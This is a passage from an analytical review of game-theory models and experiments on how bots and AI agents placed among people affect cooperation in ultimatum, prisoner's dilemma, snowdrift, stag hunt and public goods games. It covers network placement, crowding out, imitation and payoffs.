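
Every refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing. If 58 AI receivers join a population where all the humans are unfair or lenient, they refuse 37% of low offers. The human proposers' average payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.57, while the human receivers still get 0.10. If fairness never spreads, this loss continues for as long as the agents remain.

Getting people to make fair offers doesn't recover the loss either. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation makes people richer overall, but a fair deal in the ultimatum game divides the same sum as an unfair one and just moves 0.4 from the proposer to the receiver. So the operator has to value equality for its own sake or expect benefits that the game leaves out. Proposers who turn fair also give half the sum to every AI receiver they meet, and in practice that money would presumably go to whoever runs the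 agents.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models agents that are more likely to accept higher offers and that try to offer each person the least that person will accept. This rewards people for demanding more. In one equilibrium, people make offers good enough for the agents but demand more than that from each other, so they reject every offer another person makes. With agents involved in 10% of encounters, as in the main simulations, people would earn nothing in the other 90%.

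Some bots in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* also lower their neighbours' payoffs. The harshest subtract 1 from every neighbour, cooperator or defector, which is as much as a player earns from mutual cooperation. This doesn't change cooperation in a well-mixed population, because it affects everyone equally. On a grid it can increase cooperation, because the bots end up mostly among defectors.

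When the temptation to defect was small and there were no bots, 58% of people on the grid cooperated, and the average payoff was 0.58 per neighbour. If the harshest bots occupy 10% of the sites and everyone cooperates, the average is 0.80, so people gain more from the extra cooperation than they lose to the punishment. But each additional bot lowers the average, and when bots occupy more than 21% of the sites, people are worse off than with no bots, even if everyone cooperates.

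### Who decides what is fair?

Someone has to choose the agents' standard of fairness in advance, and that standard differs between models. In the groups of ten that Santos and colleagues modelled, the "high" offer is 60% of the sum, so the proposer keeps 40% and each of the nine receivers gets less than 7%. An equal split would require an offer of 90%.

The agents' standard affects which offers people settle on. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's main example, the agents accept an offer of a quarter about half the time and are more likely to accept anything higher. When these agents succeed, people settle on offers close to a quarter rather than equal shares. Setting the agents' standard at half removed the equilibrium in which people reject one another's offers, so in this model, asking for too little was riskier than asking for an equal split.

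However, people do not always consider an equal split fair. Niszczota and Antoniou note that proposers who had to work for the money may feel the other person deserves less. An AI receiver that always demands half would refuse their lower offers too. It would also refuse the 40% that people offer on average, so both players would get nothing because the offer was a tenth of the sum short of half.

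Enforcement can also spread a harmful norm. In an experiment reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), people contributed more to a common fund when they could punish one another, even though contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group.

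## Does it matter who is connected to whom?

Most of the results so far describe well-mixed populations, but people deal mainly with their neighbours, colleagues and friends. In models that give each person a fixed set of neighbours, cooperators can survive without any agents because they form clusters and help one another. Agents scattered through such a network change what their neighbours earn and take up places that people would otherwise occupy. Depending on the model, this either protects the clusters or breaks them up.

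### How clusters protect cooperators

Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, credit Nowak and May with first showing that it matters who is connected to whom, using a square grid with a player on every site. In the donation game with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and four neighbours per player, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −2 while each of its neighbours earns 1.5, so it probably won't last long. But along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.5. The defector opposite has only one and earns 1.5, so the block of cooperators can grow. A cooperator at a corner of the block has two neighbours of each kind and earns only 1, so the block can also shrink.

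In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of people, so cooperators can't cluster together. In the grid simulations of *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, most isolated cooperators vanish early. A few small clusters of cooperators survive, then expand if the payoffs are favourable enough.

### Bots that people do not copy

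*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) calculates how many bots it takes to help such clusters. In its main model, everyone has k neighbours, and each site holds a bot with probability p. People play a game with their human neighbours and add up the payoffs. A neutral bot adds nothing to anyone's payoff. A tit-for-tat-like bot returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, so in the donation game a cooperator gains b − c from it and a defector gains nothing.

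At each step, one randomly chosen person copies one of their human neighbours, with each neighbour's chance of being copied proportional to e^(β × that neighbour's payoff). Nobody copies a bot in this base model, so the bots influence people's strategies only by changing their payoffs. As in Booker and colleagues' model, people pick a new strategy at random so rarely that the population alternates between universal cooperation and universal defection. Fu and colleagues measure the share of time it spends cooperating.

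Without bots, cooperation prevails more than half the time only if b/c exceeds k. When b/c is smaller, the minimum share of bots is:

- Tit-for-tat-like bots: p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)
- Neutral bots: p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1))

With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, the numerator is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 in both cases. Tit-for-tat-like bots must then make up 1/3 of the network, and neutral bots must make up 1/(0.5 × 3) = 2/3.

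The condition for neutral bots can be rewritten as b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p), where the right-hand side is the average number of human neighbours a person has, given that one particular neighbour is human. Neutral bots therefore have an effect because they reduce the number of links between people, and clusters protect cooperators better when everyone has fewer neighbours.

The condition for tit-for-tat-like bots is equivalent to kc < b × (1 + (k − 1)p). A cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, bots included. It gains b from each neighbouring bot, plus the equivalent of one extra cooperating neighbour from clustering. As k grows, the minimum p approaches c/b, the same threshold as for Discriminatory AIs in a well-mixed population. In the example, having only four neighbours lowers the requirement from 50% to 33%. The threshold for neutral bots approaches 100% as k grows, so they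 are useless when everyone meets everyone.

Cooperation rises smoothly as bots are added, and these thresholds only mark where it passes 50%, so they aren't tipping points. In their main simulations, Fu and colleagues used 800 sites with four neighbours each and a benefit of 3.5 times the cost, which puts the thresholds at about 5% for tit-for-tat-like bots and 17% for neutral ones. Their formula gives the following shares of time spent cooperating.

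| Bots' share of the network | With neutral bots | With tit-for-tat-like bots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 10% | 47% | 58% |
| 25% | 53% | 73% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% |
| 75% | 53% | 64% |

Neutral bots never do much better than a coin toss here. Tit-for-tat-like bots do considerably better, although when they make up 25% of the network they already have most of the effect they have at 40%.

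### Why cooperation peaks and then falls

Cooperation peaks because adding bots improves the payoffs of cooperating but also leaves people with fewer human neighbours to copy. In the formula, the payoff advantage is multiplied by the average of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of human neighbours among whom a person chooses. This factor is zero for someone with a single human neighbour, because they copy that neighbour regardless of payoff. When bots fill 75% of a network with four neighbours each, 32% of people have no human neighbour and another 42% have only one. The payoff advantage of cooperating may be large by then, but only the remaining 26% of people have two or more human neighbours to compare. As the bots' share approaches 100%, the time people spend cooperating returns to 50%.

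Fu and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of clusters. Too few bots fail to protect cooperators from defectors, while too many stop the clusters from forming and block the paths by which defectors could become cooperators.

In Fu and colleagues' simulations, the best share of bots was between 40% and 50% of the network, far more than a small minority. At 40%, there are two bots for every three people. The optimum rises as the dilemma gets harder. When the benefit is only twice the cost, their formula gives an optimum of about 59% for tit-for-tat-like bots and 80% for neutral ones. Bots would outnumber people in both cases, and Fu and colleagues note that their approximation then breaks down because so few people remain.

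Bots can also disconnect people from one another. In a large random network where everyone has four neighbours, people stay connected in one large group only if they occupy more than a third of the sites. The 2/3 threshold for neutral bots in the earlier example is exactly the point where the human population splits into small, separate groups, and cooperation can't spread from one group to another.

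The minimum share of bots and the shape of the curve therefore matter more to an operator than the optimum. Where the dilemma is mild, a modest number of tit-for-tat-like bots is enough to make a difference. The falling part of the curve matters only to someone who can put bots in nearly half of the positions.

### What very weak selection means

These simulations use a selection strength of β = 0.002. The largest payoff gap without bots is between a defector with four cooperating neighbours, who earns 5.6, and a cooperator with four defecting neighbours, who earns −1.6. Even that gap makes the defector only about 1.5% more likely to be copied. Copying is therefore almost random, and payoffs matter only because their small effects accumulate.

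Each simulation's result is an average across 4 billion steps, or 5 million reconsiderations per person in a network without bots. At one reconsideration a day, that is nearly 14,000 years. Because people rarely pick a strategy at random in these runs, a spell of universal cooperation or defection would last roughly 20,000 reconsiderations per person, or 55 years. A figure of 78% is therefore a long-run average and doesn't show how many people cooperate soon after the bots arrive. An operator who added bots to a defecting population might wait decades for any visible change.

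Fu and colleagues acknowledge that selection may be stronger in realistic situations. Some evidence suggests that the peak survives stronger selection. The bots in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* also affect only their neighbours' payoffs, and the simulations used an imitation strength of 10. When the dilemma was too hard for clusters to survive unaided, an intermediate share of bots again worked best, because too few left defectors' earnings intact and too many isolated people from one another.

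### If people also copy the bots

Fu and colleagues extend the model by letting people copy the bots as well, which adds the imitation channel. At such weak selection, that channel would probably be the stronger of the two for bots that visibly cooperate. *How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots* (Tunstall, 2024) gives a way to estimate this. In its version of the voter model, people are less likely to adopt the zealots' opinion than its rival, by a factor F. In a large well-mixed population, everyone ends up with the zealots' opinion once the zealots' share reaches 1 − F. A 1.5% handicap, the largest the payoffs can produce at β = 0.002, would require zealots to make up only about 1.5% of the population.

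It is less clear what people would learn from a tit-for-tat-like bot. A defector who meets one sees it defect, as with the Discriminatory AI. This question doesn't arise in the base model because it excludes copying, so its thresholds are best read as what bots can achieve through payoffs alone.

Copying also changes what happens when agents cut a network into pieces. In Tunstall's model, a small group linked to the rest of the network only through zealots eventually adopts their opinion completely, however unattractive it is, because no outsider can bring the other opinion back. In the base model of Fu and colleagues, isolation instead hinders cooperation, because an isolated group can't learn from the bots around it.

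Fu and colleagues also ran simulations with bots powered by language models. These bots were either generous (slow to punish), harsh, or "insistent" (always cooperating). The researchers again found a minimum and an optimal number of bots, both of which depended on how strictly the bots policed their neighbours. The other players were simulated too, so these runs are not direct evidence of how people would respond.

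### Cooperative bots that feed defectors

Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, changed two important assumptions. Their bots cooperate with nearly everyone, much like Samaritan AIs, and people can copy them. The population lives on a grid with eight neighbours each, and the imitation strength is 10. Defecting gains a player r against any partner, while mutual cooperation pays 1. They compared three ways in which players might choose:

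- All-or-nothing: a player always cooperates or always defects.
- Graded: a player cooperates to some degree between 0 and 1 and earns the corresponding average payoff.
- Probabilistic: a player has a probability of cooperating, makes an actual choice each time and earns whatever that choice brings.

The bots' degree or probability of cooperation was 0.9. In the all-or-nothing version, 90% of the bots always cooperated and 10% always defected.

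Without bots, clusters sustained cooperation when r was below about 0.13. Under all-or-nothing and graded strategies, adding bots reduced cooperation in this range. Above 0.13, bots raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when bots filled half the grid. Under probabilistic strategies, adding bots increased cooperation at every value of r that Si and colleagues tested. When imitation was weak, bots raised cooperation under all three kinds of strategy.

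Zhang's *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation* shows how cooperative agents can do this damage. Zhang simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each with four neighbours. Players nearly always copied their richest neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than they were. In this game, a defector surrounded by other defectors earns nothing, but one next to a stubborn cooperator keeps earning the temptation payoff. Stubborn cooperators therefore end up surrounded by "parasitic" defectors. Together they block growing clusters of cooperators, which stay small and vulnerable to invasion.

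In Zhang's simulations, stubborn defectors did less harm than stubborn cooperators. They also blocked clusters of cooperators, but no other defectors gathered around to exploit them, so the clusters could grow around them. When the temptation to defect was high, a mix of stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors making up less than 10% of the population was enough to wipe out cooperation among everyone else.

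This comparison helps explain why Fu and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. Weak selection is part of the reason, but the third-party bots above promoted cooperation even under strong imitation. The more important difference seems to be that defectors can't depend on exploiting those bots, or the tit-for-tat-like ones, for their payoffs. The damage isn't limited to one model. Si and colleagues cite an earlier study of cooperative zealots on grids, by Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and Fukuda (2016), as evidence of the same effect.

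### Why unpredictable bots do better

Under probabilistic strategies, a bot that cooperates 90% of the time still defects in one encounter out of ten, and it can then earn as much as a defector. For example, if half the sites hold bots, r is 0.1 and all the people defect, a bot with an average neighbourhood earns 3.16 when it cooperates and 3.96 when it defects, which is also what a defecting person earns.

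Si and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a person who has a bot on one side and a defector on the other. The bot has just defected and earned 3(1 + r). The defector has four bots among its neighbours. If all four cooperated, the defector earned 4(1 + r), and the person copies it. If only two cooperated, the defector earned 2(1 + r), and the person copies the bot. Over time the population splits into people who behave like the bots and people who always defect.

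The explanation assumes that a person who copies the bot adopts its 90% tendency to cooperate, even though the bot succeeded by defecting. People can see one another's actions but not their tendencies, so someone who watched a bot profit from defecting would more plausibly learn to defect. Because the result depends on people copying a disposition they can't see, it is a poor reason to build bots that defect at random.

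Zhang found a different benefit from unpredictability. Most of the harm disappeared when stubborn players had a small probability of updating their strategy like everyone else. This is probably because a stubborn cooperator surrounded by defectors sometimes defects too, which stops them from profiting at its expense. In Masuda's well-mixed model, by contrast, occasional lapses made little difference either way because there were no clusters to surround.

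### Networks with hubs

In the models above, everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in real social networks a few people have far more contacts than the rest. Cardillo and Masuda simulated 1,000 players, with six neighbours each on average, on three kinds of network: one where everybody has exactly six, one with moderate random variation, and one dominated by hubs. They placed zealots at random, started everyone else as a defector and set β to 10.

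In the prisoner's dilemma on the hub-dominated network, there was no cooperation without zealots, but it rose sharply once they made up more than 25% of the population. No such critical mass appeared for the same game in a well-mixed population under the same copying rule. (The paper gives S as 0.5 for this game, which would make it a snowdrift game, but the paper's other results use −0.5.) In the stag hunt, the jump to full cooperation came slightly earlier than in a well-mixed population. In the snowdrift game, cooperation on the hub-dominated network was already almost complete without zealots, and adding them reduced it.

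Hubs matter because they play so many games. Suppose a cooperating hub has 60 neighbours, half of them cooperators. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, it gains 30 from the cooperators and loses 15 to the defectors, for a total of 15. A neighbouring defector with six neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns only 4.5, so it will readily copy the hub. The hub then earns more because it has another cooperating neighbour. A defecting hub in the same position would earn 45 at first, but its total would collapse as its neighbours copied it and stopped cooperating.

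All of this holds only if people compare total earnings. The cooperating hub earns 0.25 per neighbour, and the defector earns 0.75. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each player's payoff by the number of neighbours, the type of network made little difference, and hubs gave cooperation only a slight boost. Whether the 25% figure is meaningful therefore depends on whether people admire those who earn the most in total or those who earn the most per relationship.

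The hubs' advantage also depends on people copying those who earn more. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) models groups contributing to a common fund, where some players follow the majority instead. This conformity made the hubs' advantage fragile. It reduced the disadvantage of cooperating when contributions brought a poor return, but it also weakened cooperation when the return was good.

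Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, likewise found that networks without hubs gave much the same results as well-mixed populations. They attribute the different results in networks with hubs to the influence of well-connected agents.

### Choosing the positions

If agents at hubs have more influence, an operator could place them there. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026) simulated this in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, using a network of 84 people reconstructed from real interactions. Sixteen of them (19%) were a committed minority that always chose a new behaviour. The others played a coordination game, in which people earn something only by matching their neighbours, and always chose the behaviour that earned them the most given their neighbours' choices.

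Everyone else eventually joined the committed players when they held the most central positions, but only a few people did when the same number of committed players held the least central ones. Ye and colleagues measured centrality by how well connected a person is to other well-connected people.

The network makes this possible because people respond to their neighbours rather than to the whole population. If everyone had met everyone else, a 19% minority would have persuaded nobody to switch unless matching on the new behaviour were worth about four times as much as matching on the old one. On a network, 16 well-placed players can be a majority of some people's contacts. Those people switch, and then their neighbours do too.

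Placement doesn't solve the harder problem of games in which defecting always gives a higher payoff. Ye and colleagues point out that in their public goods game, people who choose whatever gives them the highest payoff all end up defecting, and more examples of cooperation don't change which choice that is. Central zealots can still matter in a prisoner's dilemma if people copy successful neighbours, as in the hub simulations above. But zealots would then need high payoffs to be copied, and a hub that cooperates with mostly defecting neighbours doesn't get them. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, any cooperator's total payoff is negative when more than two thirds of its neighbours defect.

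Simulations with language models give similar results. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave agents different personalities through their instructions. When all agents had the same personality, both partners cooperated in about 40% of encounters. When the best-connected agents had a prosocial personality, this rose to nearly 70% within a few rounds. When those agents had "rational" personalities instead, cooperation was hard to establish. All the players were language models, and a prosocial personality is not a fixed strategy, so this is only indirect evidence about zealots among people.

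Finding the best positions is also difficult in practice. The general problem is computationally intractable for large networks, although Ye and colleagues note that efficient approximations exist. An operator would need a map of who is connected to whom, and people may not accept a machine in a central position. Ye and colleagues also object on ethical grounds, because targeted placement involves directly controlling some players and being able to manipulate the network. They prefer campaigns that make people more aware of a behaviour that is spreading.

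### Positions and links in experiments with people

The evidence from people is mixed. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation if participants don't know about them. The effect is stronger when the bots are spread across the network and interact with many different people than when they share the same partners. But the review also describes an experiment in which several well-dispersed hidden bots failed to raise cooperation, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. In another, participants knew that bots were present but not which players they were. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but there was no significant effect on the network as a whole.

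Changing the links in a network may work better than choosing positions within it. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. Some networks included bots that intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% at the end, a better result than with bots that played tit-for-tat. A single bot could be enough, and the method worked even when participants knew it was a bot.

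Such a bot connects cooperators with one another and steers them away from defectors, without needing anyone to copy it. It therefore builds clusters of cooperators, which scattered zealots can at best leave intact. Shirado and Christakis thus provide good evidence that the pattern of links affects how much people cooperate, but not that agents with a fixed cooperative strategy can exploit this effect.

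## When do committed cooperators make things worse?

Agents that always cooperate can lead people to cooperate less. This happens most clearly in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is a player's best choice only if the partner doesn't cooperate. If some players always cooperate, the others have less reason to. The agents' cooperation then replaces people's instead of adding to it, an effect known as crowding out.

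### Agents that do other people's share

With the snowdrift payoffs given earlier (T = 1.5 and S = 0.5), a population that responds only to payoffs settles at half cooperating, and the zealots count towards that half. Setting the payoff difference in the equations of Cardillo and Masuda to zero gives

x = 0.5 − 0.5z

where x is the fraction of ordinary players who cooperate and z is the number of zealots per ordinary player. In a population of 100 that includes 20 zealots, z is 0.25, so 37.5% of the other 80 cooperate. That is 30 people, and the 20 zealots bring the total to 50, the same as without them. The agents now do 40% of the shovelling, but people earn no more than before, because both strategies still average 0.75. Total cooperation rises only when zealots make up more than half of the population, and by then nobody else cooperates.

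Cardillo and Masuda, who call this game hawk-dove, found the decline in simulations of 10,000 players at β = 10. They attribute it to defectors exploiting the zealots. At β = 1 the effect reverses, and zealots raise cooperation among ordinary players. Their equation for large populations gives these figures for the ordinary players who cooperate:

| Zealots as a share of everyone | β = 1 | β = 10 | People respond only to payoffs |
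| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 63% | 47% | 44% |
| 20% | 74% | 43% | 38% |
| 30% | 86% | 39% | 29% |

Under weak selection, defectors copy zealots often enough to make up for the weaker incentive to cooperate. When there are only a few zealots, the two effects cancel at β = 4. At β = 10, zealots make people cooperate less, but total cooperation still rises slightly, to 55% when zealots make up 20% of the population.

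Committed cooperators can crowd out other cooperation even when people learn from their own earnings instead of copying others. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some agents never change their choice and everyone else moves towards whichever choice earns more. In the snowdrift game, total cooperation stayed the same unless the committed cooperators alone exceeded its usual level. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone except the committed cooperators defected, so Samaritans lose the benefits they bring when people copy others.

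### A group with a quota

Many shared tasks need a certain number of contributors, and extra contributors add nothing. Dong, Guo and colleagues, in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, studied group stag hunts of this general kind. In very large populations, a minority of zealots (players who always cooperate) helped cooperation start but lowered the level it reached. Zealots could also create two new stable outcomes, one where everyone cooperates and one where cooperators and defectors coexist. In smaller populations, zealots either had little effect or simply increased cooperation.

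A small example, using a game from *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), shows how the same agents can have both effects. Six players start with 1 unit each and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they have left.

A contribution makes a difference only when exactly two of the other five players contribute, because it then completes the quota. Completing the quota is worth 0.9 on average to the contributor, so a player gains by contributing when the chance of exactly two other contributors is above 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. If a share q of people contribute, that chance is 10q²(1 − q)³, which is above one in nine when q is between 13% and 72%. Below that range a group will probably miss the quota anyway, and above it a group will probably meet the quota without one more contribution.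 Cooperation therefore has to get above 13% to take hold, and it then settles at 72%.

The results below assume that agents who always contribute take some of the six places in every group and that people respond only to payoffs.

| Agents in each group | Contributions still needed from people | Barrier | People who end up contributing | Average contributors per group, including agents | Groups that meet the quota |
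| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 of 6 | 13% | 72% | 4.3 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 3% | 65% | 4.3 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | none | 52% | 4.1 | 95% |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0% | 3.0 | 100% |

One or two agents help cooperation get started, but once cooperation has settled, groups fail as often as they did without agents because people contribute less. The same happens when the agents are spread at random through a large population. When they make up 10% of it, the barrier to cooperation falls from 13% to 3%, and the final level of cooperation among people falls from 72% to 69%.

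Lower cooperation isn't necessarily a worse outcome here, because the fourth, fifth and sixth contributions are wasted, and people keep slightly more of their money when agents make some of the contributions. The danger comes if the operator withdraws the agents. With one or two agents per group, enough people still contribute to stay above the 13% barrier, so contributions recover to 72% after the agents leave. The deployment with three agents looks most successful while it lasts, but nobody else contributes. If those agents leave, contributions stay at zero, and each group loses everything nine times out of ten.

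As in the snowdrift game, the results change when people can copy the agents. If the agents are spread through the population, a few of them raise the final level of human contributions when β is below about 6. With enough agents, universal contribution also becomes stable, even though half of the contributions are wasted, because anyone who stops contributing is likely to start again by copying a contributor. At β = 1, this happens when agents make up about 10% of the population.

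### Easy tasks and hard ones

In the model of Terrucha and colleagues, people copy one another but not the agents. When the agents alone can meet the quota, people lose their motive to contribute. But when the quota is five out of six, adding enough cooperative agents increases people's contributions, because fewer people have to contribute before contributing gives the higher payoff. That threshold falls from 45% of people without agents to 6% with three agents per group, while the final level of contribution falls only from 98% to 94%. In this case the lower threshold matters much more than the lower final level, especially if few people contribute at the start.

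Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated hunts on a grid with three stags and 20 hares. A hare was worth 1 point to its hunter, and a stag was worth 5 points for each hunter required to catch it. Some hunters always went for a stag. The others predicted what everyone would do and chose the prey with the highest expected reward.

- If two hunters could catch a stag, adding committed stag hunters lowered the group's earnings, because the others could already coordinate without them.
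- If it took three or four, a few committed hunters helped but too many did harm.
- If it took five or six, adding more always helped.
- If it took seven or more, a few made no difference, and only a larger number improved the outcome.

These hunters were planning algorithms, but there is some evidence of crowding out in people. Terrucha and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar game in which three people played alongside three agents. These agents had avoided the loss in earlier sessions, yet the mixed groups succeeded no more often than groups of six people. People in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they contributed less. They knew about the agents, so they may have contributed less partly because they were willing to exploit machines.

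### Agents that match people's behaviour

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three ways to design agents for a public goods game. Each of five players can pay 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r and divided equally among the players, so each contributor gets back r/5 of their own payment. A player loses money by contributing when r is below 5, but as long as r is above 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when no one does.

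Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing. Players with higher scores had more offspring, and over 10,000 generations the probabilities evolved. In each game, one "central" player faced four others, some of whom were agents, and only the central player's score counted. The agents followed one of these policies:

- Mandatory cooperation: every agent always contributed.
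- Player control: each player had a second evolving probability, which decided how often the agents in its group contributed. The agents paid for their own contributions.
- Mimicry: each agent contributed with the same probability as the central player.

Requiring the agents to cooperate raised total contributions in proportion to the number of agents, but it didn't change players' behaviour. Players still contributed only when r was high enough for them to contribute without agents. When players controlled the agents, they evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

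Only mimicry lowered the return at which players began to contribute. If a share ρ of the other four are mimics, a central player who contributes brings in 4ρ further contributions as well. Contributing then pays when r × (1 + 4ρ)/5 is at least 1, which gives a threshold of

r = 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

With one mimic among the other four, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5. With two it is 1.67, and with four it is 1.

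Mandatory cooperation fails in this model, but this is consistent with Masuda's results because players here never copy agents. Samaritans also have no effect in the donation game when players don't copy them.

Mimicry's success depends on the assumption that each agent mirrors one central player and only that player's score counts, which would be hard to meet in practice. In a real group with several people, an agent can't match all of them at once if they behave differently. If each agent instead copies one person in its group at random, mimicry still works but needs more agents. With one agent and four people, each person's contribution brings in an extra quarter of a contribution on average, and the threshold falls only to 4. In general, the threshold equals the number of people in the group, so two agents reduce it to 3 and three agents reduce it to 2.

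Mimics can also leave people worse off than agents that always contribute. If r is 1.5 and two of a player's four partners are mimics, the return is too low for players to contribute, so the mimics contribute nothing either and everyone gets zero. Two agents that always contributed would give each player 0.6. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that mimics can copy defection and that their model assumes agents observe and reproduce people's behaviour without error.

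### The same mechanism can spread defection

Imitation does not inherently favour cooperation, because a fixed defector is always available to copy, just as a fixed cooperator is. Under Booker and colleagues' formula, a population of 100 people who copy at random (β = 0) cooperates half of the time when there are no agents. Adding one Samaritan raises this to 99%, and adding one Malicious AI, which always defects, lowers it to 1%.

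Under strong selection, fixed defectors make less difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because most people defect anyway. They do the most harm where cooperation would otherwise be widespread. For example, in the donation game with c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, Samaritans making up 9% of a large population get everyone else to cooperate. Extending Cardillo and Masuda's equation to include fixed defectors added by somebody else gives the following results.

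| Samaritans | Fixed defectors | Ordinary players who cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 0% | 100% |
| 9% | 1% | 83% |
| 9% | 5% | 55% |
| 9% | 9% | 43% |

One agent that always defects for every nine Samaritans is enough to turn about a sixth of the people back to defection. Full cooperation is then impossible, just as zealots on both sides prevent consensus in the voter model. An operator can therefore expect full cooperation only if nobody else deploys agents that defect.

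In the stag hunt, fixed defectors can destroy cooperation that would otherwise sustain itself. With the payoffs given earlier, hunting stag has the same advantage when most people cooperate as hunting hare has when most defect. At β = 10, zealots making up 28% of the population can turn a large population of defectors into cooperators, so the same share of fixed defectors can do the reverse. Each person's payoff per encounter then falls from 1 to 0.

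Fixed defectors are much less effective at stopping cooperation before it starts. If they make up 20% of the population in the same game, the share of cooperative zealots needed to tip everyone else into cooperating rises only from 27% to about 30%. Most people are already defecting at that stage, so having a few more defectors to copy makes little difference.

When people respond only to payoffs, it takes more fixed defectors to block cooperation in the stag hunt. Huang and colleagues show that there must be so many defectors that the population could not reach the tipping point even if everyone else cooperated. With these payoffs, that means more than half of the population.

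Shela and Arefin examined fixed cooperators and fixed defectors in populations that already have some way to sustain cooperation. People might help those who have helped them (direct reciprocity) or those with a good reputation (indirect reciprocity), or they might interact mainly with relatives, members of their own group or neighbours in a network. With fixed cooperators, these populations tended towards full cooperation or became unstable. Fixed defectors stabilised a mixture of cooperation and defection under direct and indirect reciprocity, but led to either coexistence or full defection under the other three mechanisms.

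This fits the idea that reciprocity gives people some protection. People who help only those who help in return, or only those with a good reputation, lose little to a fixed defector once they recognise it, while people who help every neighbour keep losing to it.

Agents that never cooperate can even increase human cooperation when people need to make up for them. Suppose that three of the six places in the quota game go to agents that never contribute, and the quota is three. All three people must then contribute to meet it, so each person's contribution completes the quota only if the other two also contribute. People therefore gain by contributing only when more than a third of them do so. If the share of contributors starts above this threshold, it rises until everyone contributes and no group fails, but if it starts below, contributions collapse. The agents make each person indispensable,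 but they also raise the threshold from 13% to 33%. Terrucha and colleagues also found that people contributed more alongside uncooperative agents when the risk of loss was high.

### What the extra cooperation costs

Even when agents succeed in raising cooperation, people may not benefit. The bots described earlier that change their neighbours' payoffs without playing are the clearest example. On a grid, they take up places that potential partners would otherwise fill. If bots occupy a share ρ of the sites and add an amount a to each neighbour's payoff (a negative a is a penalty), the average payoff per neighbour when everyone cooperates is

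1 − ρ + ρa

In *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, people had an average payoff of 0.58 without bots when the temptation to defect was small. Bots that do nothing (a = 0) therefore leave people worse off once the bots fill more than 42% of the sites, even if everyone cooperates. This limit is twice the one given earlier for the harshest bots.

Generous bots can reduce cooperation. When the temptation to defect was small, adding more bots lowered cooperation if each bot raised each neighbour's payoff by more than 0.5. Generous bots, like the harsh ones, end up mainly among defectors, so the extra payoff helps defectors resist the growing clusters of cooperators.

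When the temptation to defect was larger, cooperation collapsed without bots, and generous bots failed to restore it. People's payoffs still rose because the bots added to them. If these bots occupy 30% of the sites and add 1 to each neighbour's payoff, people who all defect average 0.3. If bots that do nothing occupied the same sites and everyone cooperated, people would average 0.7. An operator could mistake the bots' gifts for success by checking only whether payoffs had risen, or miss the losses caused by penalties by checking only cooperation.

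The paper also considers bots that treat cooperators and defectors differently, in populations where people tend to meet others who behave as they do. Only the difference in treatment affects how well cooperation spreads, so a bonus of 0.25 for cooperators works exactly as well as a fine of 0.25 for defectors. But the bots have to keep paying the bonus for as long as they remain, whereas nobody pays the fine once everyone cooperates. The model leaves out the expense of the bonus, which the operator would have to cover in practice.

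## Do people copy one another as the models assume?

Most of the favourable results for zealots require people to copy others with little regard for their earnings. Experiments support part of this assumption, because earnings only loosely influence what people do next. But much of the switching in these experiments doesn't look like copying, and it is doubtful that cooperation spreads beyond the people who meet a committed cooperator directly.

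### Four hundred students on a grid

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had people play a game built like the theorists' simulations. They recruited 400 biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a player made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Cooperating cost €0.10 per neighbour and gave that neighbour €0.30, which makes this a donation game. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer reshuffled them every round.

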